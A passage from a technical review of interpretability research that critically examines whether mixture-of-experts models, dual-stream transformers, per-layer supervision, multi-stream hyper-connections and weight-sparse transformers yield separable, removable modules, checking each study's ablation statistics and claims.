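Salomone and colleagues scored the same ablations in several ways, and only Arabic passed under every method they could apply to it. Spanish looked separable on one collection of translated passages, but the spill into Arabic appeared on Wikipedia articles, the independent text used for the language figures in the table.

Whether the maths family looked separable depended on the metric. Masking it lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on a set of maths problems and by 11 points on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, so maths looked entangled with general reasoning. When the researchers instead measured the probability the model assigned to the correct answers, the same ablation looked selective. Their explanation is that solving problems uses reasoning that maths shares with other subjects, while scoring a short answer hardly uses it. This is plausible,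 but the accuracy test was a single run on only 25 maths problems and 80 exam questions, so the drops amount to four problems and about nine questions.

The result for code was the opposite. Masking the family of code experts made no difference to accuracy on 60 programming problems, but it raised the loss on the text of such problems by 1.29 nats and on the text of maths problems by 0.62. These experts clearly help the model predict code. It is still unclear whether the model needs them to write working programs, since a small effect could easily go undetected with only 60 problems.

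To check that their method can find modules where they exist, the researchers applied it to Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the models in which Bandarkar and colleagues had found separate experts for languages and subjects. On the overlap measure that Han and colleagues used for neurons, the top experts for two languages scored 0.60, but those for a language and a task scored only 0.19. The corresponding figures for Command A+ were 0.49 and 0.40. These figures measure overlap in routing, and the paper reports no ablation result for the Qwen model. The check therefore shows that the method can detect separate routing, but not whether the ablation test would have confirmed the modules. The study also had no negative control, meaning a model known to lack modules, so it is unknown how often the test passes a family that it should reject.

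A repeat at full precision strengthens the Arabic result. The first version of Command A+ stored numbers in 4 bits. According to Cohere Labs' *command-a-plus-05-2026-w4a4*, the model's documentation, this compression applies only to the experts, so it could have distorted the parts being tested. With 16-bit numbers, masking the Arabic family raised the loss by 1.81 nats instead of 1.80, and Arabic was again the only family to pass the stricter rule. Spanish, which had passed the looser rule by 0.002, now failed it by 0.015.

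Salomone and colleagues suggest that Arabic separates because its distinctive script and vocabulary make it easy for the router to identify. But Chinese also has a distinctive script, and its family failed by a wide margin. They concede that one surviving module isn't enough to show why Arabic is special.

### Heavily used experts are not always the important ones

The Command A+ study also masked up to 32 of the experts that the router used most widely across all kinds of text. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell gradually, and by only about 11 points.

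Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested the link between use and importance more directly, in three smaller MoE models. At each of 200 token positions, they ranked the active experts by a routing or activation statistic, such as how often the router picks each expert overall. They zeroed the output of the highest-ranked expert and measured how much the next-token loss rose, then did the same for the lowest-ranked expert. If the statistic tracks importance, zeroing the highest-ranked expert should usually raise the loss more.

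They tried four statistics at five layers in each model, 60 comparisons in all, and none met their standard of evidence. The average difference between the two rises was never more than 0.23 of its standard deviation. The samples were too small to rule out weak links, but the results don't support the common practice of deleting experts because the router seldom uses them.

Engmann and colleagues report one exception. In the last layer of the model OLMoE, the router's weight for an expert on that token predicted the damage, with an effect of 0.231 standard deviations. This result differs less from the 60 failures than they suggest. They discarded a nearly identical effect, 0.222 in a Qwen model, because a second significance test didn't agree with the first. The second test gave $p = 0.019$ for the OLMoE result, which also misses the corrected threshold of 0.01.

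The null results are partly due to most single removals doing almost nothing. In five of OLMoE's first ten layers, Engmann and colleagues removed seven of the eight active experts at one position, and the loss rose by less than 0.09 nats on average. In the last layer the average rise was 0.431 nats, but the median was under 0.02, so most of the damage fell on a minority of tokens. These results show that a test on single experts has little damage to measure, much like single-head ablations in GPT-2. They don't show that a model could run on an eighth of its active experts, because each removal was confined to one layer and one position.

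In models that also process images, experts can likewise be used without being needed. *Lit Up but Not Needed* (2026) reports that some experts in Qwen3-VL are active only on images. Removing all of these and the 727 least-used experts, together 24% of the total, lowered no test score by more than 5 points, while removing a random set of 1,454 experts lowered the score on one visual test by 11.6 points. In Gemma-4, removing the 123 vision-only experts lowered the average score by 1 point, the same as removing 123 random ones. Removing a set of heavily used experts that serve both images and text lowered it by 13.5 points. So the vision-only experts, which looked most like a vision module, were close to the least necessary for vision.

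Rarely used experts aren't necessarily dispensable, either. *How to Loop MoE* (2026) compared the least-used experts in eight models with random groups of experts that handled the same share of tokens. Masking the least-used group never did less damage than masking the random groups.

Some of this resilience may come from the MoE design itself. *Deconstructing Pre-training* (2026) ablated the most important 1% of MLP neurons in OLMoE and in a related dense model, OLMo-7B. Recall of factual relations fell by about 35% in OLMoE and about 96% in OLMo-7B. Removing a body of knowledge would therefore be harder in the MoE model.

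### What the experts specialise in

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) give the most favourable account of experts as modules. They looked for 58 concepts, such as parts of speech or elements of computer code, in 12 MoE and dense models. A single neuron in an expert usually signalled a concept better than a single neuron in a dense model, and the advantage grew as the router used a smaller fraction of the experts. However, the MoE tests used only tokens that the router had sent to the expert being tested, so the router had done part of the sorting.

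Herbst and colleagues then had a language model describe what each of several hundred experts does, based on the text where the expert's output was largest. Another model used these descriptions to distinguish text that strongly activated the expert from text that activated other experts, and most descriptions scored above 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The experts appeared to be narrow specialists. One closes brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, and another completes rules from role-playing games. On this account, the families in Command A+ failed because "maths" and "code" are the wrong categories, and a module for closing brackets might have passed.

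The evidence that these experts cause the behavior in their descriptions is weaker. For 30 experts in OLMoE, Herbst and colleagues wrote prompts that should trigger the expert and measured its direct contribution to the expected word. In most cases, the expert ranked among the top eight in its layer. But OLMoE uses only eight experts per token, so this ranking means only that the router chose the expert and that its contribution was positive. The contribution is also a direct effect in McGrath and colleagues' sense, and later layers may offset it. Herbst and colleagues didn't remove any of the experts to test whether, for example, the model stopped closing brackets.

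Wang and colleagues are much more sceptical about reading functions from routing. Because the router is a matrix, two tokens with vectors $h_i$ and $h_j$ can't receive very different scores unless the vectors themselves differ:

$$\lVert Ph_i - Ph_j\rVert \le \lVert P\rVert\,\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert$$

The router therefore adds no categories of its own, and experts specialise in whatever regions the model's vectors form. These regions need not match the subjects people would name. The researchers compared written solutions to 30 competition maths problems. Two solutions to the same problem by different models shared about 60% of their most-used experts, which was no higher than the overlap between solutions to different problems by the same model.

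They also found that an expert's importance can depend on whether the model is processing a prompt or generating an answer. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, they kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers. The loss rose by less than 10% on prompts alone, but substantially on text that included the model's answers. A researcher who picks experts by watching the router on prompts, or tests an ablation only on prompts, could miss the experts that matter for answers.

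The two groups disagree less than their titles suggest. Wang and colleagues accept that different kinds of text tend to use different experts, and a region of similar vectors could well correspond to something as narrow as a closing bracket. The groups differ on whether one short description can cover everything an expert does. Later work supports both sides. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) found that experts divide broad domains into finer ones, such as Java and the code behind web pages, which fits Herbst and colleagues' view. *RouterInterp* (2026) found that explaining when the router picks a given expert takes several unrelated topics. Such an expert might close brackets and also do something different, and removing it would damage both.

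The choice of expert can affect what a model writes. In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) forced tokens onto chosen experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B by adding a constant to those experts' scores. In Python, a colon after a variable's name can introduce its type, such as "int". When the researchers sent that colon to the experts that normally process the colon in clock times, digits made up 79% of what the model wrote next, compared with 9% without the intervention and 2% with random experts.

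Topics were harder to steer. Forcing the model to use experts typical of Chinese religious words made English religious words about seven times as likely as forcing random experts did, but their probability stayed below 1% and the text hardly changed. The method gave each forced expert about 96% of its layer's weight, more than twice what the router's first choice normally gets. When the researchers gave the religion experts only an equal share of the weight, the effect disappeared. As in Han and colleagues' study, showing that experts can influence the output doesn't show that the model needs them to produce it.

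*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) offers an explanation for why a router can favour certain experts on a domain's text without those experts being modules for that domain. In six models, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues scored every neuron by the size of its contribution on text from each domain and kept the top 6.25% in each layer. Two samples from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15% to 24%. Neurons selected for only one domain were concentrated in relatively few experts, and the router favoured those experts on that domain's text. But those experts also contained neurons used for other domains.

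Masking a whole expert would then remove part of the target function along with parts of several others, which is roughly what happened to most of the families in Command A+. Zhou and colleagues also report ablations showing that their models rely on a domain's top neurons. As in dense models, neurons seem to be better units than larger parts. Although the architecture clearly separates experts, ordinary training does little to make the boundaries between them match the boundaries between functions.

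## Separate streams and a prediction loss at every layer

Dividing the MLPs into experts doesn't change the residual stream, and later components can still compensate when earlier ones are removed. Researchers at the Georgia Tech Research Institute tried to change both, first by splitting the stream in two and then by adding a prediction loss at every layer.

### Two streams instead of one

Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, split the residual stream into a token stream $x_t$ and a context stream $x_e$, whose sum $x$ does the work of the ordinary stream. The token stream starts as the vectors for the input tokens, and only attention writes to it. The context stream starts at zero, and only the MLPs write to it:

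$$x_t^{(\ell+1)} = x_t^{(\ell)} + \text{Attn}\big(x^{(\ell)},\,x_t^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad x_e^{(\ell+1)} = x_e^{(\ell)} + \text{MLP}\big(x^{(\ell)}\big)$$

A head uses the sum of the streams to determine which positions to attend to, but it copies information only from the token stream. It therefore can't copy the result of an MLP's computation to a later position. For example, if an MLP computes at the word "Colosseum" that the text is about Rome, a head can copy only the word, and an MLP at the later position has to compute Rome again.

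A stricter version freezes the token stream, so that it holds the original token vectors at every layer. The weights still train as usual. Attention and MLPs both write to the context stream, and a head always carries input tokens, so its attention pattern shows directly which tokens it draws on.

The other design choice is how freely the heads can exchange information. Each head has its own slice of the vector. Independent mixing transforms each slice with its own small matrix, so nothing passes between slices. Kronecker mixing adds whole slices together, using one learned weight for each pair of heads, but doesn't mix the numbers within a slice. Dense mixing, the ordinary kind, lets any number in the vector affect any other. For a vector of 512 numbers and eight heads, one mixing step needs 32,768 weights with independent mixing, 64 with Kronecker and 262,144 with dense.

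Kerce and Fox describe these options as a ladder on which each can do whatever the stricter ones can. That isn't true of the two in the middle, since 64 weights can't reproduce what 32,768 do inside the slices. Still, the measured costs rise in the order they expected. Their models had about 29 million parameters and learned from school materials in maths, science and reading:

| Mixing in attention | Mixing in MLPs | Validation loss | Increase |
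|---|---|---|---|
| dense | dense | 2.42 | – |
| Kronecker | dense | 2.48 | 2.5% |
| independent | dense | 2.50 | 3.3% |
| independent | independent | 2.62 | 7.9% |

They recommend the Kronecker version. Its MLPs remain dense, so they still combine the slices of all the heads.

An 8% increase in loss, from 2.42 to 2.62 nats, lowers the geometric mean probability the model gives the correct token by about 18%. The table leaves out the increase in loss from splitting the stream, because the dense model in its first row already has two streams. In a separate comparison, splitting the stream raised the loss from 2.58 to 2.67, or to 2.66 with the token stream frozen. If the two relative increases multiply, the recommended version's loss is about 6% higher than an ordinary transformer's.

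A companion paper, *Interpretable-by-Design Transformers via Architectural Stream Independence* (Kerce and Fox, 2026), compared its models with an ordinary transformer and found that freezing the token stream made performance 1.6% worse. Also making attention independent brought the total to 5.2%, and making the MLPs independent brought it to 16%. That last model had 40% fewer weights than the ordinary transformer, which probably explains part of the difference.

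Splitting the stream doesn't always make a model worse. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, gave a transformer one stream for predicting the next token and another for storing information that later predictions will need. With 1.6 billion parameters, it matched a standard transformer trained on 47 billion tokens while using 2.6 times fewer tokens. They wanted better predictions rather than removable parts, but their result suggests that any loss in performance from splitting depends on how the stream is divided.

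### Removing a stream, or some of its heads

To check that the two streams do different things, Kerce and Fox trained a Kronecker model normally and then zeroed one stream at a time. Zeroing the context stream raised the loss from 2.85 to 3.12 (9.5%), and zeroing the token stream raised it to 3.89 (36%). Replacing the token stream with the vectors of random words raised the loss to 3.65 (28%).

Random words increased the loss by 28%, or 0.80 nats, and zeros increased it by 36%, or 1.04 nats. They misread these figures, writing that the random words hurt more, "28% versus 36%", and take this as a sign that the model relies on learned structure in the token stream. Neither replacement carries any information about the text, so the loss of information can account for at most 0.80 nats of the damage from zeroing. The rest, at least 0.24 nats, must come from the zeros themselves, an effect Li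 and Janson call spoofing.

These ablations also don't target a particular function. The token stream contains the words themselves and everything that attention has moved, so the stream is necessary and a model can do very little without it. But a rise in overall loss can't show whether removing the stream leaves any of the model's abilities intact.

The companion paper comes closer to testing selectivity. Kerce and Fox used stories such as "Tim saw a key and a box. He used it", where "it" should refer to the key because a key is a tool. Some heads attend differently depending on which object comes last. They suppressed these recency heads and measured whether the model still attended more to the tool than to the container, as it should if position and meaning are separate.

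Kerce and Fox expressed the loss of preference as Cohen's $d$, the change divided by the spread of the scores. It was $-0.158$ for the model with a frozen token stream and independent attention, which they regard as the best design, and $-0.298$ for the standard transformer. In the abstract, they compare $-0.158$ with $-0.672$ "in baselines", but the $-0.672$ belongs to the variant with independent MLPs, which is the most tightly separated model. The favoured model's loss was about half that of the standard transformer, and even this difference is hard to interpret. In the favoured model, the average preference for the tool fell from 0.0058 to 0.0008, a loss of 86%. The supposedly entangled variant lost 66% of its preference, which had initially been more than three times as large. Kerce and Fox conclude that the favoured model's understanding of meaning "remains intact", but its preference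 for the tool seems to have been very small from the start.

The case for specialised heads has a similar weakness. In the model with independent attention, a head in the fifth layer picked out the right antecedent of a pronoun 48.3% of the time, which *The Dual-Stream Transformer* contrasts with 25% to 30% for heads in a dense model. But the companion paper found a head in the second layer of a standard transformer that scored 46.9%. So an ordinary model can have a specialised head that is about as good, and the architecture may mainly affect which layer it appears in.

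### A loss at every layer

Kerce (2026), in *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, makes a stronger claim. The starting point is the Hydra effect, which Kerce blames on how ordinary training scores a model. Only the last layer's prediction counts, so an early layer can leave work for later ones to correct, and several layers end up doing similar things. The proposed remedy is to make every layer predict the next token and to penalise it for its errors:

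$$L = L_{\text{final}} + \lambda\sum_{\ell=0}^{4} w_\ell\,L_\ell, \qquad w_\ell = \frac{\ell+1}{6}, \qquad \lambda = 0.1$$

The model has six layers, numbered 0 to 5. $L_\ell$ is the prediction loss after layer $\ell$, computed with the same output step that the last layer uses. The weights $w_\ell$ add up to 2.5, so the five extra losses together count a quarter as much as the final loss. Layer 0 has a weight of only 0.017.

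It is unclear whether the extra losses reduce redundancy. They train every layer to predict the same answer, which could equally lead the model to compute that answer several times. But what an early layer writes stays in the stream, so later layers may not need to compute it again. Experiments are needed to tell which effect is stronger.

The model also uses a frozen token stream and gated attention. In gated attention, each head multiplies its output by numbers between 0 and 1:

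$$y_h = g_h \odot (A_hV_h), \qquad g_h = \sigma(Q_hW_h + b_h)$$

Here $A_hV_h$ is the head's ordinary output, $Q_h$ is the query it uses to choose where to attend, $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies element by element. A head with a gate near zero is effectively switched off for that token. The method comes from *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), which tested it in models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. The gates were mostly close to zero, and they improved performance. They also stopped the first tokens of a text from attracting far too much attention. The gates appeal to Kerce because they might push heads to specialise and because they show which heads are active.

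The control model, C2, has the same frozen stream and gates, and was trained on the same school texts with the same settings. It lacks only the extra losses. This is a sensible way to isolate their effect, but it means neither model is an ordinary transformer.

For 10,000 tokens, Kerce found the layer at which each model's leading prediction stopped changing. By the second layer, 26% of predictions had settled in the supervised model, against 5% in the control. But the measurement passes each layer's vector through the output step, and only the supervised model was trained to make its early layers readable that way. The control's early layers may contain the answer just as often, in a form that this step can't decode.

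### The ablation results

Kerce then zeroed pairs of heads. "Entity heads" attend to mentions of people and things, and "anchor heads" attend to words that mark the structure of a sentence. The three tasks were to keep a word's capitalisation, to match a pronoun to someone's gender, and to solve Winograd schemas, which are pronoun puzzles that depend on knowledge of the world. The change in the probability of the right answer was as follows:

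| Task | Cases | Heads zeroed | Supervised | Control | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalisation | 8 | entity | −11.4% | −2.1% | 5.4 |
| Gender | 16 | anchor | −2.0% | −0.3% | 6.7 |
| Winograd | 50 | entity | +1.15% | +0.05% | 23 |

These ratios are the source of the paper's main claim, that per-layer supervision makes ablation effects 5 to 23 times larger. The paper also reports a steering experiment, in which Kerce multiplied the entity heads' attention by factors from 0 to 1.5. Capitalisation rose smoothly with the factor, over a range 4.3 times as wide as in the control. If this result holds up, it is useful because a developer could turn a behaviour down without switching it off. It is not independent of the ablation result, since a factor of 0 is the ablation. The curve also covers only capitalisation, so it doesn't show what else changed with the factor.

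The ratio of 23 is the weakest of the three. The 95% intervals for the Winograd mean include zero for both the supervised model (−0.38% to 3.12%) and the control (−0.12% to 0.23%). The ratio of the two means is large mainly because the control's mean is so close to zero. The sign of the supervised model's mean is also uncertain, though Kerce reads the positive sign as evidence that entity heads interfere with reasoning.

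The spread of the Winograd results is better evidence. The effect on individual cases had a standard deviation of 6.32% in the supervised model and 0.63% in the control. With 50 cases, a tenfold difference is very unlikely to be chance, so the two networks do respond differently to losing these heads. Kerce calls this "the signature of unmasked modularity". Another possible explanation is that the supervised model gave the right answers higher probabilities to begin with. If an ablation lowers the log-odds of the right answer by 0.5, a probability of 50% falls to 38%, a drop of 12 points, while a probability of 3% falls to 1.8%, a drop of about one point. The same change in log-odds therefore looks about ten times as large in the first case. Measuring the changes in logits would have avoided this problem.

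The capitalisation figures are inconsistent. The table gives −11.4% for the supervised model and −2.1% for the control, but a heatmap of the same ablations gives −2.7% and −0.7%. Neither set can be a change in accuracy, the term used in the text, because accuracy on eight cases changes in steps of 12.5 percentage points. Perhaps the table gives the change relative to the starting probability and the heatmap gives it in percentage points. The two sets would then agree if the starting probabilities were about 24% and 33% respectively. But the gender figures are identical in both places, so the table would have to mix two units. The heatmap's figures give a capitalisation ratio of 3.9, which is below the claimed range of 5 to 23.

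### Were they the same heads?

The heatmap also shows what each pair of heads did to the other tasks:

| Heads zeroed | Model | Capitalisation | Gender | Winograd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | supervised | −2.7% | −0.2% | +1.1% |
| Anchor | supervised | – | −2.0% | +0.3% |
| Entity | control | −0.7% | −3.3% | 0.0% |
| Anchor | control | – | −0.3% | +0.3% |

Zeroing the control's entity heads lowered the probability of the right pronoun by 3.3%, the largest gender effect in either model. If redundancy protected the control from ablation, this shouldn't have happened. Kerce treats it as a sign of entangled functions, but a simpler possibility is that these heads have a different function in the control.

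The appendix makes that quite likely. For both models, it lists heads 2 and 3 of the last layer as the anchor heads and heads 4 and 5 as the entity heads. Training can put a function in any head, so there is no particular reason to expect head 4 to do the same job in both models. A fairer comparison would find the heads that matter most to each task in each model. Among the pairs in the heatmap, the strongest effect on gender is 2.0% in the supervised model and 3.3% in the control, which reverses the supervised model's advantage.

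The paper mentions only one model of each kind. Repeating the training from several random starting points would show how much these numbers vary by luck. The paper also doesn't mention zeroing random pairs of heads, which would show how much damage removing any two heads causes. The claim is about a method of training, but the intervals for the Winograd results describe only the variation between puzzles for two particular networks.

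The position of the removed heads is also a problem. Self-repair depends on later components, but Kerce removed heads only from the last layer, where only one MLP and the final normalisation follow them, so no later head could compensate. Small effects in the control are therefore poor evidence of self-repair, and large effects in the supervised model are poor evidence that training removed it. Ablating heads in the first few layers and comparing their direct and total effects in both models would be a much better test.

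### One rule, two verdicts

The Command A+ study's limit on off-target effects, one third of the on-target effect, gives a rough check on the claim that the supervised model is modular and the control is not. The table below treats increases and decreases alike. It takes each model's entity heads as a possible module for whichever task they affected most, and changes only the source of the capitalisation figures:

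| Model | Task taken as target | Source for capitalisation | On-target effect | One third | Worst off-target effect | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | capitalisation | heatmap | 2.7 | 0.90 | 1.1 (Winograd) | fails |
| Supervised | capitalisation | table | 11.4 | 3.80 | 1.15 (Winograd) | passes |
| Control | gender | heatmap | 3.3 | 1.10 | 0.7 (capitalisation) | passes |
| Control | gender | table | 3.3 | 1.10 | 2.1 (capitalisation) | fails |

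According to the table's figures, the supervised model has a capitalisation module and the control has no gender module, but both findings are reversed if we use the heatmap's figures. The heatmap is probably the safer source, because Kerce defines the effect as a difference in probability and the heatmap seems to use that definition throughout.

None of this shows that the control is the more modular network. Choosing gender as the control's target after seeing the damage is the kind of selection that the Command A+ researchers prevented by fixing their families in advance. The supervised model's failure also depends on a Winograd effect that may be zero and, if real, was an improvement. But a conclusion that reverses when one number is taken from a different part of the same paper is too fragile to support a claim of causal separability.

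The results for the supervised model's anchor heads are inconclusive. Their effect on gender was 2.0%, so the limit is 0.67%, and their Winograd effect of 0.3% is within it. The text describes their effect on capitalisation as minimal, but the heatmap has no figure to compare with the limit.

### Hidden modules or a different network

Kerce claims both that supervision exposes modules that standard training hides and that modularity can be "engineered rather than merely discovered". The first claim is about latent modularity and the second is about trained-in modularity. The experiment can't establish the first because the control and the supervised model have different weights. Finding a capitalisation head in one doesn't show that the other has one.

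To show that a module was hidden, an experimenter has to find it in the network where it was supposedly hidden, as Saha and colleagues did with their recurrent networks. The obvious test for the control here would be to look for heads with a large direct effect and a small total effect. In the last layer, the two effects can differ only through one MLP and the normalisation, which leaves little room for anything to be hidden.

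The experiment supports the claim that, in one pair of small models, the extra losses came with greater sensitivity to the removal of certain heads. This sensitivity could be useful by itself for removing a capability, but it isn't the same as selectivity.

It is also unclear how much the extra losses contribute compared with the split stream, because both models have the split. In *Stream separation improves Bregman conditioning in transformers*, Kerce (2026) trained models with one or two streams, each with and without the extra losses. To estimate how well linear edits should work inside each model, Kerce measured the effective rank of a matrix, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which a small push changes the predictions. In the middle layers of ordinary models, the effective rank was only 8 out of 516. Splitting the stream raised it by up to 22, and the extra losses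 helped less. The split may therefore matter more for steering, but this experiment measured geometry and did not test what happens when a part is removed.

### Four parallel streams

Another family of models has several residual streams for reasons that have nothing to do with interpretability. In a design called manifold-constrained hyper-connections, each layer combines the streams into one vector, processes it, and distributes the result among them again:

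$$X_{\ell+1} = H_{\text{res}}X_\ell + H_{\text{post}}^{\top}F_\ell(H_{\text{pre}}X_\ell)$$

The rows of $X_\ell$ are the streams, and $F_\ell$ is the layer. $H_{\text{pre}}$ sets how much the layer reads from each stream, $H_{\text{post}}$ sets how much it writes back to each, and $H_{\text{res}}$ sets how the streams mix. Each row and column of $H_{\text{res}}$ sums to 1, which keeps the mixing from amplifying the signal. Unlike the token and context streams, these streams have no assigned roles.

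Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, trained a model of this kind with 781 million parameters and four streams, and asked whether the streams had divided the work among themselves. They zeroed two streams at a layer and measured how far the model's predictions moved, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Then they restored one of the two. If $D_{ij}$ is the divergence with streams $i$ and $j$ both zeroed, and $D_j$ the divergence with only $j$ zeroed, restoring $i$ gives

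$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{D_j}{D_{ij}}$$

Averaged over layers, restoring stream 0 but not stream 2 reversed 81% of the damage, and restoring stream 2 but not stream 0 reversed 75%. Peng and colleagues conclude that these two streams are largely redundant. Streams 1 and 3 held similar representations, but restoring stream 3 reversed 82% of the damage, while restoring stream 1 reversed only 67%. Peng and colleagues found no pair in which both streams were needed to restore performance.

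We would expect this pattern from an OR gate, but the recovery figures are weaker evidence for redundancy than they appear. If the damage from two streams simply added up, their two recoveries would sum to 100%. The sums in this model range from 138% to 155%. However, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change, so two streams that push the predictions equally far in the same direction would each recover 75%, for a sum of 150%, without either being a backup for the other. This is only a rough guide because the changes here weren't small.

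Either way, the streams have clear boundaries but don't look like modules, because the model can keep much of its behaviour after losing one. The study tested only one model and had no single-stream version for comparison. The model was also weak, passing the knowledge check on only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts. *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026) ablated streams in models that acquired them during fine-tuning, and found that a stream's importance varied from prompt to prompt. If a stream's role changes with the prompt, it would be hard to remove a single function by removing that stream.

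Streams do become different when they are trained for different tasks. Agarwal, Maitri and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, converted a pretrained model into one with two or four streams and trained it for document search. In one version, half the streams fed a score based on matching words and the other half fed a score based on matching meanings. In the other, all the streams fed both scores. The streams all started out identical, so any difference between them must have come from this training.

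In the shared version, the streams stayed very similar throughout. In the specialised version, streams with different objectives diverged only in the last layers, and streams with the same objective stayed similar. Specialisation also improved the search results. For the smaller model with two streams, the average score on 13 benchmarks rose from 0.431 to 0.449. The gain remained without direct mixing between the streams, so it seems to come from what the layers read from each stream and write to it.

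This shows differences produced by training more clearly than the per-layer losses do, because the two versions share a starting point and differ only in which streams feed which score. It resembles Béna and Goodman's finding that dividing a network into groups isn't enough to make the groups specialise. But Agarwal and colleagues measured how similar the streams were and how the layers used them, and streams 1 and 3 in *Ablate and Rescue* show that similarity doesn't reliably predict what a model loses when a stream is removed. The two objectives also still shared streams through most of the network, so one objective could probably be removed cleanly only near the output.

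## Transformers trained with almost all weights at zero

Splitting the residual stream limits where heads and MLPs can write, but every neuron in an ordinary MLP can still read every number in the stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead removed most of the individual connections, training transformers in which as few as one weight in a thousand is nonzero. They looked for the circuit behind each of 20 small tasks. A circuit is a part of a network that can perform a behaviour by itself, and it is faithful if it does so in the same way as the whole network. Some of the circuits were small enough to draw in full, but later work has questioned whether they are faithful.

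### Keeping only the largest weights

The models resemble GPT-2. Most have eight layers and a residual stream with 2,048 dimensions, which the paper calls channels, and they learned from Python code that larger OpenAI models had written. At each training step, the optimiser updates all the weights. The researchers then kept only the $k$ largest in each matrix, ignoring their signs, and set the others to zero:

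$$W \leftarrow \text{Top}_k(W + \Delta W)$$

Here $\Delta W$ is the update. $k$ starts at the number of weights in the matrix and shrinks steadily, usually over the first half of training but over the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 ends up nonzero. A weight at zero can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough.

According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), each neuron has only a few dozen connections instead of thousands. This limit tends to concentrate each concept in a few channels, because a neuron can read only a few. Suppose a neuron can have 20 input weights and its output depends on whether the text is inside a string. It can read that fact with one weight if a single channel carries it, but if the fact is spread over 200 channels, all 20 weights cover only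 a tenth of them. Using several neurons for one concept also takes more connections, because each neuron needs its own. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that in the more complex tasks, concepts are still spread over several components that also do other things.

The models also have mild activation sparsity. At most points in the network, they keep only the largest quarter of the activations and set the rest to zero. This helped somewhat, but a stricter limit gave a worse trade-off between performance and circuit size.

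*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) uses activation sparsity alone. Its small model has ordinary dense weights, but only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP can be active at once. For 14 of 15 prompts from children's stories, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to give the model's chosen word at least 95% of its usual probability, and the median was 12. So a model can have small circuits without having most of its weights at zero. But each of these circuits explains one word in one prompt, whereas the OpenAI circuits have to perform a task on many prompts.

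### How pruning finds a circuit

In each of the 20 tasks, the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of Python code. In one task, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string, because sets and strings need different operations.

Gao and colleagues looked for circuits made of very small parts. A node is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. To choose the nodes, they gave each one an adjustable number $\tau_i$ and ran the model with modified activations. In slightly different notation from theirs:

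$$\hat{x}_i = m_i x_i + (1 - m_i)\mu_i, \qquad m_i = 1 \text{ if } \tau_i > 0, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

where $x_i$ is the node's activation and $\mu_i$ is its average over the training data. A node with $m_i = 0$ is therefore mean-ablated. The model's own weights stay fixed while the search adjusts the $\tau_i$ to minimise

$$L_{\text{task}} + c\sum_i m_i$$

The first term is the task loss, and the second adds a fixed penalty $c$ for every node kept. Because $m_i$ jumps from 0 to 1, it has no useful gradient, so the algorithm uses the gradient of a smooth curve instead. Finally, it adjusts the number of nodes until the task loss is 0.15. At that loss, the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the right continuation is about 86%.

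For each model and task, the researchers ran the pruning algorithm 256 times to tune its settings, and they let it rescale and shift the pruned model's final scores. Both steps help find small circuits, but they also make it easier to find one that works by accident.

### Closing a string

The best-known circuit closes strings, and it has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In a prompt with a string to close, it works as follows:

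1. In the first MLP, one neuron responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal to decide where to attend, so the last token attends to the opening mark and ignores the text in between.
3. The head copies the second neuron's signal from that position to the last token.
4. A positive signal there raises the score for a double closing mark, and a negative signal raises the score for a single one.

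The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine of them. The other 32 could serve other functions, so removing even a small circuit could have side effects.

One measurement suggests the side effects might be small. Setting the head's query channel (the signal from the last token that starts the search for a quotation mark) to zero raised the loss on general Python code by only 0.00015 nats per token. But this is an average over all kinds of code, so serious damage to something rare could go unnoticed. The measurement also covers only one part of the circuit.

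### Counting brackets

Another task is to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, which depends on whether it is inside another list. The circuit first marks every opening bracket. A head in layer 2 then attends almost equally to all earlier tokens, so its output is the average number of opening brackets per token. A head in layer 4 makes the model predict two closing brackets if this average is above a threshold.

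Averaging is an unreliable way to count brackets because the result also depends on the length of the list. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in ten tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model correctly predicts two closing brackets. If the list grows to 40 tokens with no more opening brackets, the average falls to 0.05, and the model predicts only one.

Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and then found it in the full, unpruned model. Errors on long lists varied with the strength of the channel that carries the average. The researchers could also cause the opposite error by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list. These tests are probably the paper's strongest evidence that a circuit describes the full model, because they used the unpruned model and prompts unlike those in the pruning task.

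To get this simplified account of bracket counting, the researchers removed several components by hand and rescaled others to compensate. One removed component was a head in layer 3 that does essentially the same counting as the head in layer 2 and strengthens its result. Sparse training therefore doesn't prevent duplication, and anyone removing bracket counting would have to deal with both heads. The simplified circuit's six channels also have 283 edges to the rest of the network, far more than the 41 in the string circuit.

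### How much smaller the circuits are

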